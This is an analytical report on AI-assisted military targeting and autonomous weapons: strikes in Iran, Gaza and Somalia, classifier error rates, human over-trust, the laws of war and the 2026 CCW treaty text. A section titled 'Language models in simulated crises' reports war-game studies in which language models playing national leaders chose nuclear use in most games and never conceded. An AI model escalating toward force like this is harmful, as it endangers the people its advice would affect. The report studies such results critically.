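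Both accounts could be true, since an analyst can trust a program's recommendation and dismiss its warning. The error began with people. A CNN report carried by KEYT cites an official who said the failures went back years and through several layers. A school can be left in a database of military sites without any AI involved, but faster software makes it easier to attack a site based on an old entry before anyone checks it.

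David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believes a human made the final decision in the AI-assisted Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the strike hit a school even though it satisfied the simplest version of human control, in which a person has to approve every attack.

The most detailed account of AI targeting in Gaza covers the first months of the war, not 2025 or 2026. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *"Lavender"* (+972 Magazine, 2024). They said a program called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. The Israeli military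 denied this. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

The officers were anonymous and Abraham published no internal documents for these figures, but the accounts of six people with direct experience are better evidence than most public claims about secret software. Later reporting covers new tools more than particular strikes. In March 2025, for example, The Guardian reported that Israel's signals-intelligence unit was building a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations. Newcastle University (2026) puts the estimated death toll in Gaza since October 2023 at more than 75,000. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many of those people died because a program had marked someone as a target.

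Somalia is a rare case with figures from before and after US forces introduced the Maven software, in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Most of that rise reflects the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

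The figures cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes earlier in 2017 by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". But the figures are evidence against the claim that AI targeting made the campaign visibly safer for civilians. The comparison will be harder to repeat for 2026. US forces had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia by the end of November, but US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

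### How an accurate classifier produces a bad list

A program can classify nearly everyone correctly and still produce a list of suspected fighters that is mostly civilians. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 people are fighters. The army's classifier (software that sorts people into categories) flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians.

The program flags 95 of the 100 fighters and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 civilians. About two-thirds of the 293 people on its list are therefore civilians. Yet the manufacturer could honestly advertise an accuracy of 98%, because the program classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 people correctly.

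The list has more civilians than fighters because the town has so many more civilians. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were fighters, the same program would flag 950 fighters and 180 civilians, and 84% of the names would be right. So a program that works well on a front line, where most people are soldiers, can be dangerous in a city, and front-line tests would not reveal the problem.

Human reviewers can correct many of these errors if they use information the program didn't have. If they caught nine in ten of the wrongly flagged civilians, about 20 would remain on the list. About 99 would remain if reviewers only checked that each person was male, as the officers described doing in Gaza, assuming half of the flagged civilians were men.

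Ukraine's 70% figure is the share of real equipment that the program finds. Without the false alarm rate, nobody can work out how often a marked object is really a target. The 10% figure for Lavender is instead the share of flagged people who were not militants. Applied to 37,000 names, it would mean about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

### Bad weather, camouflage and cardboard boxes

Image-recognition software learns from examples and does worse on anything unlike them. A program trained on tanks in summer fields may fail to recognize tanks covered in snow or half hidden by smoke. Air Force Times reported that, according to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, but nobody outside the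 military has comparable figures for the version used in Iran.

An enemy can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because soldiers camouflage them. Decoys exploit the opposite error, in which the software mistakes a fake target for a real one. An inflatable tank only has to share the features that the software was trained to detect in real tanks.

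Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a detection system unnoticed, after engineers had spent days training it on them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a small tree. The system detected none of the eight because it had learned what people look like when they walk. A human guard would have noticed the Marines giggling under the box.

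The same software error can also affect many weapons. If one pilot mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, other pilots may not make the same mistake, but every drone running the same program may make it in the same conditions. In the accident at Lohatla, by contrast, a broken part set off a single gun.

### Reviewers who agree too quickly

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is worthless. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone and briefly saw a series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for friend or enemy. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked friend or enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer.

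When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, roughly chance. This happened even though the researchers had shown them images of civilian victims beforehand and asked them to take the task seriously. The participants were not trained drone crews and had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion. An analyst with a second source would presumably resist better, but one with 20 seconds and a blurred image is in much the same position as the participants.

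How much people trust AI depends partly on their experience with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make an officer more likely to trust AI too much.

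The pace of war is a weak excuse for short reviews when the target is a fixed site, such as a school, though armies often use it. Spending a full hour rechecking each of the 1,000 targets hit on the first day in Iran would have taken 125 analysts one eight-hour shift, and they could have done it before the war began. Analysts have less time to check a moving target such as a rocket launcher, which may drive away within minutes.

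Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of the work on a target. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut back the Pentagon office for preventing accidental strikes on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). After the Minab school strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports. This could help because software can compare thousands of old database entries with new images, but reviewers could also trust the added AI checks too much.

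### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models, the technology behind chatbots, make military decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model surrendered or gave way completely.

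Payne's games had no human players, so the result does not show that people would have been more careful. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared people with older models. In that study, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the players. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted with small changes to the scenario.

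No government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and newer models have replaced all of those tested. The more realistic danger is that a tired staff officer asks a model for options and gets a list that favours the use of force. The studies of over-trust suggest the officer would often follow it.

### What armies gain

Speed is the best-supported benefit. Ukraine's defence ministry says arranging fire on a target by hand could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, by which time the enemy may have moved. It also says software can cut the time analysts spend searching images by up to 90%. Joseph Votel, a retired US general, favours AI in target selection for its speed, according to Task & Purpose (2026). The pace of strikes in Iran is consistent with these claims.

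But speed didn't win that war, and nearly nine months after it began, Iran was still striking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also said the systems had largely worked as programmed, so the strategy was more to blame for the disappointing results than the software.

Autonomy also helps drones resist jamming, but most of the evidence concerns last-stage guidance, where a person still picks the target. It could protect soldiers too, because drone pilots have to stay within range of the front, and their radio signals can reveal their position to the enemy. An army that launches drones with no pilot needs fewer people there. This benefit is plausible, though there seem to be no public figures on how many lives it has saved.

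The claim that AI could spare civilians is the most important for a treaty and has the least evidence behind it. In its favour, software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and a drone with no crew on board can wait for a clearer picture. But Maven did worse than human analysts in the Pentagon's own data, and civilian deaths per strike in Somalia rose after Maven was introduced there. Testing the claim properly would mean comparing strikes that used AI with similar ones that did not, but the US military says it has "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes used AI, according to Newcastle University.

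## Do the existing laws of war already cover these weapons?

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reaffirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. They still disagree about whether those laws are enough. The United States, Russia and Israel say existing law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), while the Red Cross says it does not adequately address the specific risks of these weapons.

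Both sides start from the premise that the laws of war bind the users of a weapon, not the weapon itself. The CCW expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft that states debated in Geneva, puts the law's obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".

### One attack, five hours after launch

Suppose a commander launches an armed drone at 6 a.m. Its software will search a square of farmland, ten kilometres on each side, until noon and attack the first enemy tank it recognises. Nobody watches its video, and at 11 a.m. it dives on something.

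Lawyers disagree about when this attack began. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that it began at 6 a.m., when the commander activated the drone, because the law requires people to make the legal judgements and no person makes any after that. If the attack began at 11, the commander's duties would apply when the commander might be asleep. On the ICRC's reading, the commander has to judge in advance every strike the drone could make anywhere in the square before noon, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

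The rule of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A tank normally qualifies because of what it is, so a commander who allows a drone to attack only tanks at 6 a.m. can expect them still to be lawful targets at 11. But a bus qualifies only while the army is using it. If the drone's target list included buses that had carried troops that morning, it could hit one that had gone back to taking villagers to market.

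The commander also has to know what else the software might mistake for a tank. The ICRC says that launching without this knowledge would be an indiscriminate attack, which the law already forbids.

A drone that hunted soldiers would be much harder to use lawfully. The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means, with Belgium and France treating it as surrender and Canada and the United States treating it as an offer to talk. The commander cannot know at 6 a.m. whether a particular soldier will be surrendering at 11. Using such weapons in swarms could also violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

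Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both can change in five hours. At 6 a.m. the tanks are in open fields, preparing to advance. By 11 a.m. one of them has parked beside a clinic and the enemy is withdrawing, so destroying that tank would endanger more civilians and achieve less.

Commanders can estimate such risks, but an estimate may not show whether a launch is lawful. Suppose a commander estimates that 95 of 100 possible strikes would harm no civilians and the other five would kill 20 each. The average is one civilian death per strike, which many commanders would accept for destroying a tank, but 20 deaths might well be excessive. Because the rule refers to expected harm, a government could defend the launch by citing the average. The ICRC says that every possible strike must comply,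 which could rule out the launch unless the commander kept the villages out of the search area.

The rule on precautions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. If the drone sends back no video, nobody can see that the attack should be called off. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. On that argument, the law might have required the commander to use a piloted drone on a glass fibre, but only if it could have reached the same tank.

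A commander can therefore set the type of target, the boundaries, the hours and the number of strikes at launch. Tight limits leave little time or space for circumstances to change. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles for ten minutes over open sea passes all these tests fairly easily, but the six-hour search over farmland is much harder to justify. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons now in use work under limits like the gun's, away from civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene.

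### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is meant to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield. A member state that studies, develops or buys a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some governments that drafted the protocol wanted an international body to do this, but the idea won little support, so each state reviews its own weapons. It can assign the review to a standing committee or a single official, and it does not have to publish the results.

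Most states apparently do not carry out these reviews. More than 170 have joined the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The estimate is old, and some ministries may review weapons without disclosing it, but the figure would have to be far too low for most states to be conducting reviews. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, all wealthy and Western, and does not include South Africa, which is a party to the protocol.

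The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both review their weapons. The United States does so as policy and says Article 36 does not reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that bind every state. On that view, a future administration could drop the reviews without breaking international law. Buchan partly disagrees and argues that the general duty to ensure respect for the laws of war requires a review before a weapon enters service. This duty to review would be narrower than the one in Article 36, which also covers research and development.

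Reviews work best on weapons that stay the same. Once a reviewer has tested a new artillery shell, later shells of the same design should behave much like it, but software may change after its review. If a supplier updates a drone's targeting program every two weeks, there will be 26 versions a year, and the ICRC says any change that affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets calls for a new review. Few defence ministries have the lawyers and test ranges to review weapons that often.

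A system that keeps learning after launch is even harder to review, because by the time it strikes it is no longer the version the reviewer approved. The ICRC believes that such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal. This objection does not apply to image-recognition software that developers train beforehand and leave unchanged in flight. But even the developers may be unable to explain why the software marks one object and not another, so reviewers have to rely on test results, which may not hold in a new place or season.

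Private companies often hold those results. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja note that contracts and trade secrets can keep performance data from the people who need it for a review. They want armed forces to build reviews into each stage of development and to review any AI function that the law regulates, even if the system is not strictly a weapon. Any government could do this now, but Goussac and Liivoja do not present national reviews as a substitute for international rules.

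### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Suppose a drone hits a bus and kills the civilians aboard. The state that used the drone is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it owes compensation if the strike broke the law. Nobody has to prove that a particular person meant to kill civilians. But victims can rarely sue a foreign state over a wartime strike, so they usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim.

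A commander can be liable for launching an unlawful attack. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who knew that the software misidentified buses as tanks, and that buses used that road, could face trial. A commander who was only careless would more likely face military discipline or no penalty.

Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol also hold commanders responsible for subordinates' violations that they should have prevented. Russia relies on these articles, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). The articles do not fit this case well because a drone is not a subordinate, but they would cover a commander who let a crew keep launching drones it did not understand.

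The operator who typed in the search area is judged by much the same legal tests as the commander, but usually has less information. A developer is further removed from the attack. One who deliberately built software to hit civilians could be an accomplice to a crime, but an ordinary programming error is not a war crime. American law also gives contractors considerable protection from lawsuits over equipment they built to the government's specifications.

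Campaigners conclude that an autonomous weapon could cause harm for which no one is held responsible. Stop Killer Robots says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. According to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States replies that commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon all stay accountable. The ICRC agrees that people cannot delegate their legal duties to a machine.

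The reply is right about unlawful strikes, since the state remains responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. It is weaker when nobody acted unlawfully. Even if the weapon had passed its review, the tests had shown no confusion with buses, and the commander had set sensible limits, an unforeseeable fault could still have sent the drone into the bus. The law judges an attacker on the information reasonably available at the time, so in that case there may have been no violation for which the commander or the state could be held liable.

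A guided missile with a broken fin can produce the same result, so autonomy did not create this gap. Autonomy could widen it, though, because software can fail in more unforeseen ways. It also makes fault harder to prove, since investigators would need the drone's logs, the supplier's test data and the commander's briefing notes. The army or the company holds all of these and may keep them secret, as with the Minab inquiry.

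### The case for leaving the law alone

The opponents' best argument is that the existing rules already produce sensible answers. They permit the ship's gun and cast serious doubt on the six-hour search over farmland, although nobody wrote them with either in mind. The ICRC's own analysis supports this argument, since the ICRC derives most of the limits it wants from existing law and says a rigorous weapons review should already impose many of them. If so, a government that reads the law carefully doesn't need a treaty to know what to do.

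The United States also argues that no single standard of control can suit every weapon. A defensive system shooting down drones may have only seconds to react, while a munition circling over a city may give an operator time to examine the image. A rule strict enough for the munition could make the defensive system useless. Mako and Al-Thani report that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

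That wording would change the substance, because judgement and care describe what the commander does at 6 a.m., while control would also cover what the commander can still do at 11. An officer could plan the farmland search carefully and in good faith and still have no way to stop it once it started.

The United States also argues in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) that the technology could help armed forces obey the law. Russia likewise claims that well-designed autonomous weapons are more precise and do not tire. If the two countries are right, a ban could push armies back to cruder weapons such as unguided artillery. The argument is sound in principle, but there is little evidence that AI has spared civilians in actual wars.

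In a 2021 paper to the expert group, Russia said the law "does not need to be modernized or adapted". Russia is a poor advocate for this position, because its forces have used piloted drones controlled through fibre-optic cables to hunt civilians in Ukraine. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, according to the Lieber Institute. Deliberately killing civilians is already a war crime, so the attacks do not reveal a gap in the law, but they do show that a government's assurance that it follows the law may be worth little.

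### The case for new rules

Governments that accept the same general rules can still disagree about what those rules require. One may think proportionality allows a six-hour search and another only ten minutes, and no text settles the matter. A treaty could set such limits openly, so that weapons developers would know what to build and commanders would not have to work out the law from first principles before each launch.

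The ICRC's best precedent is the landmine, which it calls a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off. The general rule against indiscriminate attacks applied to mines, but civilians kept stepping on them. States adopted specific restrictions in 1980, tightened them in 1996 and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty in 1997. Mines have killed far fewer people since, although several military powers refused to join the ban.

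In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. The ICRC considers such early bans the most successful, partly because no army has to give up a weapon it relies on. Armies already rely on autonomous weapons for some uses, such as ship defence, but perhaps not for attacks on people.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric made the same argument in a joint appeal on 25 August 2026. In 2023 they had asked states to agree on rules by 2026. In the new appeal, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own. They said the gap between the technology and the rules had widened, and that negotiations on a binding instrument "must begin now".

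At a briefing that day, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told journalists that nobody had confirmed the use of fully autonomous weapons to target people, though he thought events were heading that way (UN Information Service, 2026). He also said the appeal sought to ban only the most dangerous systems and restrict the others. The appeal is therefore a warning about future use, and the case for acting now depends on how likely one thinks that use is.

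How much a treaty would add to existing law depends on what goes into it. The main prohibitions in the Geneva draft "largely reiterate" existing law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC criticized the draft for not banning weapons that target people and for dropping an earlier limit to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. It wanted both measures included so that the text would not "merely restate" the law. Without them, the treaty would still make the law clearer, but the American objection that it is unnecessary would be much stronger.

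### A machine and a human life

Many supporters of a treaty would object to these weapons even if they never hit the wrong target. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, as saying that no machine should ever be able to "decide whether a human being survives or dies". He argued that machines do not understand the value of human life. On this view, a person who kills another should at least have to recognise the victim as human and have the chance to hold fire, and neither happens when software matches a shape to a target profile.

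One answer is that a human, not the machine, makes the decision. The ICRC itself says a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. An artillery shell does not understand the value of life either, and the gunner who fires it may never see the people it kills. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the shell, the survivors would have good reason to prefer it.

But the gunner aims at a particular place at a particular moment and can ask who is there. The commander who launched the drone at 6 a.m. considered only a category of target, and at 11 the drone killed someone who seemed to belong to it. Better software would make the category more accurate, but the commander still would not have considered the person killed. The ethical objection is therefore harder to refute than the claim that machines make too many mistakes, though it is less likely to persuade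 someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

The objection also applies to some weapons the ICRC would allow. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow some that target tanks, whose crews would die without anyone having considered them individually, just as a soldier on foot would. The distinction is easier to defend on practical grounds, since a sensor can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise a surrender.

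Supporters also find a legal basis for the ethical argument in the Martens Clause, an old provision that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases no treaty covers. In a 2025 submission, Russia replied that these principles cannot by themselves justify banning a weapon. That objection is serious because the clause is vague, and governments that believe public conscience rejects these weapons would have a stronger legal case if they wrote that into a treaty.

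### Gaps in the law and failures to apply it

Existing law covers some of the worst recent cases. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so relying on an old database entry for the school in Minab, or approving names in Gaza after 20 seconds each, raises questions about whether they followed the law. The same questions arise about states that have promised to review new weapons but do not. A new treaty would not by itself make these attackers or states more careful, and one limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to Minab or Gaza, where people approved the targets.

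The legal gaps are narrower. No treaty addresses whether a weapon may select people as targets by itself, and the general rules leave room to argue that it may if the area contains only enemy soldiers. No treaty obliges the United States or Israel to keep reviewing their weapons. Victims of an unforeseeable malfunction may have no claim against anyone, but a treaty could require the state to compensate them even if no one was at fault.

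States have also set no general limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. The commander in the example could tell an inquiry that a six-hour search over farmland was reasonable. Critics could call it reckless, but they could not cite a rule that sets a shorter limit.

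## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons forbid and require?

The closest thing to a draft treaty is a set of "elements" that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026. If states turned it into a treaty, a commander who sent a drone to search farmland for six hours would have to limit the search, but the treaty would probably set no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. It would also not specifically ban autonomous weapons that attack people, although the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to add such a ban.

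Diplomats chose the word "elements" because they had no agreement to write a treaty. France's delegate reminded colleagues of this on 3 September, two days before the talks ended, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). The November conference left open whether any later rules would be binding, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

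### How the text grew and then shrank

In 2023 the group had already agreed that states should limit the types of targets these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). That year it also received a three-year mandate to work out what an instrument might contain.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, turned its discussions into the "rolling text". In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN members, he called it his "best guess" at what the elements could look like. Its five parts covered the definition, the laws of war, prohibitions and restrictions, further measures such as testing, and accountability. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from 26 November 2024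 and several from 2025.

The chair had particular trouble with the definition. During the September 2025 session he issued a revised definition on Wednesday, more suggestions on Thursday and a paper on the definition's key verbs on Friday. That day, Brazil read out the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate and proposed leaving any remaining disputes to the negotiations. The signatories included Germany, France, Pakistan, Lesotho and Malawi, but not South Africa.

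Over the next year, the need for consensus weakened the text. In March 2026, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In the final week, the chair deleted a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. Some delegations had rejected the verb "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it.

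On the last evening, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which lets a meeting run past midnight and still officially end that day. The group formally adopted its report on Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it finished in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. A week later, Austria complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

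The Dutch foreign minister announced an agreement by 128 countries, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 parties, and consensus means only that none of them objected, so some may not support the text.

### Two tiers

The text follows the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons in all circumstances and allows the rest under conditions. The CCW already uses both methods, since one of its protocols bans blinding lasers and another restricts mines.

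Banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others is politically attractive. A government that relies on automatic guns to protect its warships can't support a total ban, but it can support a treaty that sets conditions for those guns and bans other weapons. Campaigners can accept this approach too. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called the structure of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework".

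Governments can agree on a two-tier treaty without agreeing on what belongs in each tier. Such a treaty could ban only weapons no army wants, or everything except ship defences. In the September 2026 text, the first tier bans little that the laws of war do not already forbid.

### Which weapons count

Neither tier applies to a weapon outside the definition, so delegates argued over individual words. In December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's working definition covered a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

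The group's name and mandate both include the word "lethal". Read literally, the word could exclude a munition that destroys unmanned radar stations, or let a manufacturer argue that a weapon meant to wound is not covered. The December draft largely removed this limit by adding a sub-paragraph under which a weapon still counts even if it could be used without killing anyone. The chair's team had also removed text defining "lethal", according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

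The word "select" distinguishes autonomous weapons from most guided weapons. A guided missile engages a target by itself, but a person has chosen the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core". The word "engage" excludes decision-support software, which proposes targets but does not attack them.

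"Identify" is harder to justify. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes another definition that uses only two verbs, "select and engage". Adding a third can only narrow the category, because a weapon must then perform all three tasks to qualify. Suppose an officer identifies a column of enemy trucks and releases six munitions, which divide the trucks among themselves. The software selects and hits each truck, but one could argue that the officer identified them.

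On the last day, the chair read out an understanding that partly settles such cases. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon is autonomous if they give it only a category, such as "tanks", and it selects which objects to hit. The column of trucks would be a specific group. The Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack would count as autonomous if Ukrainian investigators are right that it searched for a type of object, such as a propane tank.

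The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but had not adopted them. So an army could not exempt a weapon by calling it defensive. Similarly, a munition that can find and attack any truck by itself would presumably remain an autonomous weapon even if an officer sent it to attack one particular column.

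That reading makes the definition broader than many armies would like, but it is an explanation the chair gave orally for the record, and a later conference could drop it. The text also describes the definition as provisional. A sub-paragraph in the December draft explicitly allowed for excluding certain types of systems later, so governments that want an exception for ship defences can still ask for one.

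### What the first tier bans

The December draft had three main prohibitions on use. The first covered weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. The second covered weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The third covered attacks on civilians and civilian objects. All three restate general rules, though the second applies them to software that behaves unexpectedly.

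The International Committee of the Red Cross already interprets existing law as forbidding a commander to launch a drone without knowing what else its software might mistake for a tank. A treaty would make that interpretation harder for governments to deny, which could matter in practice.

The adopted version covers fewer stages of a weapon's life than the draft did. Human Rights Watch found that the final text removed references to design and development. The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was also removed, so a company could build an autonomous weapon that no army could lawfully use and sell it abroad without violating any prohibition in the text. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons reach someone other than the buyer. South Africa's delegation asked for a ban on development, production and deployment at the earlier assembly in Luanda in 2023.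 The September text would meet at most the demand on deployment.

Diplomats also narrowed the text from international law in general to the laws of war, according to Human Rights Watch. The laws of war apply in armed conflict, while human rights law also covers police and prison guards in peacetime and permits lethal force only as a last resort. A treaty with the narrower scope would do little to protect prisoners from an automatic gun at a prison fence.

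### Conditions for the rest

For weapons that pass the first tier, the main condition is human control. The South African delegation asked for "meaningful human control" in Arusha in October 2026, but the Geneva draft used "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful". The chair had proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in May 2025, on the grounds that most states think the right amount depends on the situation. To illustrate the problem, he asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has intervened. He answered "Probably not", but could not say exactly where the line was.

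The United States wanted "judgement" without "control", but both words remained in the adopted text. This was a success for the states that wanted "control", though how much they gained depends on the measures attached to that word.

Under the December draft, a person in a responsible chain of command would have to assess the legal duties. Users would have to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during flight, without human involvement. Users would also have to keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

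Under another measure, users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" means that a weapon could comply even if nobody could stop it once it was in the air. The drone over the farmland could comply if a timer shut it down at noon, even if a tank had parked beside a clinic at 11 and nobody could call the drone back. A government that took "control" seriously would want to require both safeguards, at least for weapons used near civilians.

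The draft used the word "should" for these measures and gave no figures. There is a reasonable case for leaving figures out, since a ten-minute search may be too long over a city and a six-hour search acceptable over open ocean. But negotiators could set different maximums for different places, or require commanders to record the limits they choose and their reasons. Without either rule, two armies could apply the same sentence and let their weapons search for very different lengths of time.

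The chair told states in September that the adopted text still specified how people exercise control. The July draft had also required the functions that find and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it had required traceability and explainability. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. The chair tried to save the paragraph by defining them more closely, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final text omits all four, along with a reference to ethical considerations.

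The four words would have set different requirements. Suppose an army tests a drone's targeting software a thousand times. If it recognises tanks in 990 tests, it is fairly reliable. If the army also knows that the ten failures all happened in fog, the software is fairly predictable, because a commander can avoid flying the drone in fog. If the software is explainable, an engineer can find out why it fails in fog. If it is traceable, an investigator can reconstruct what the drone detected before it hit a bus, and who had set its limits.

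There are reasonable grounds to object to an explainability requirement. Nobody can fully explain how a modern image-recognition program reaches a particular result, so a strict rule might ban nearly all such programs. The objection is much weaker for traceability, which mostly requires keeping records. Without traceability, the investigations that legislators like Mpapane want would be harder to conduct.

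The text still requires states to ensure that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. It previously required states to ensure that people do understand them, but the chair changed this in the last week too, because he considered actual understanding difficult to guarantee. A state might now comply by supplying an accurate manual, even if the crew never read it.

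### Reviews, training and blame

Legal reviews are one area where the wording became stronger. In the December draft, states "should" review these weapons, and by the last evening this had become "must". But the chair had also reworded the paragraph to respect "varying national obligations", and Türkiye announced that it would review weapons only as its own obligations required. Türkiye, like the United States and Israel, never joined the protocol that makes reviews compulsory. On Türkiye's reading, "must" would add nothing for countries that currently have no treaty duty to review weapons.

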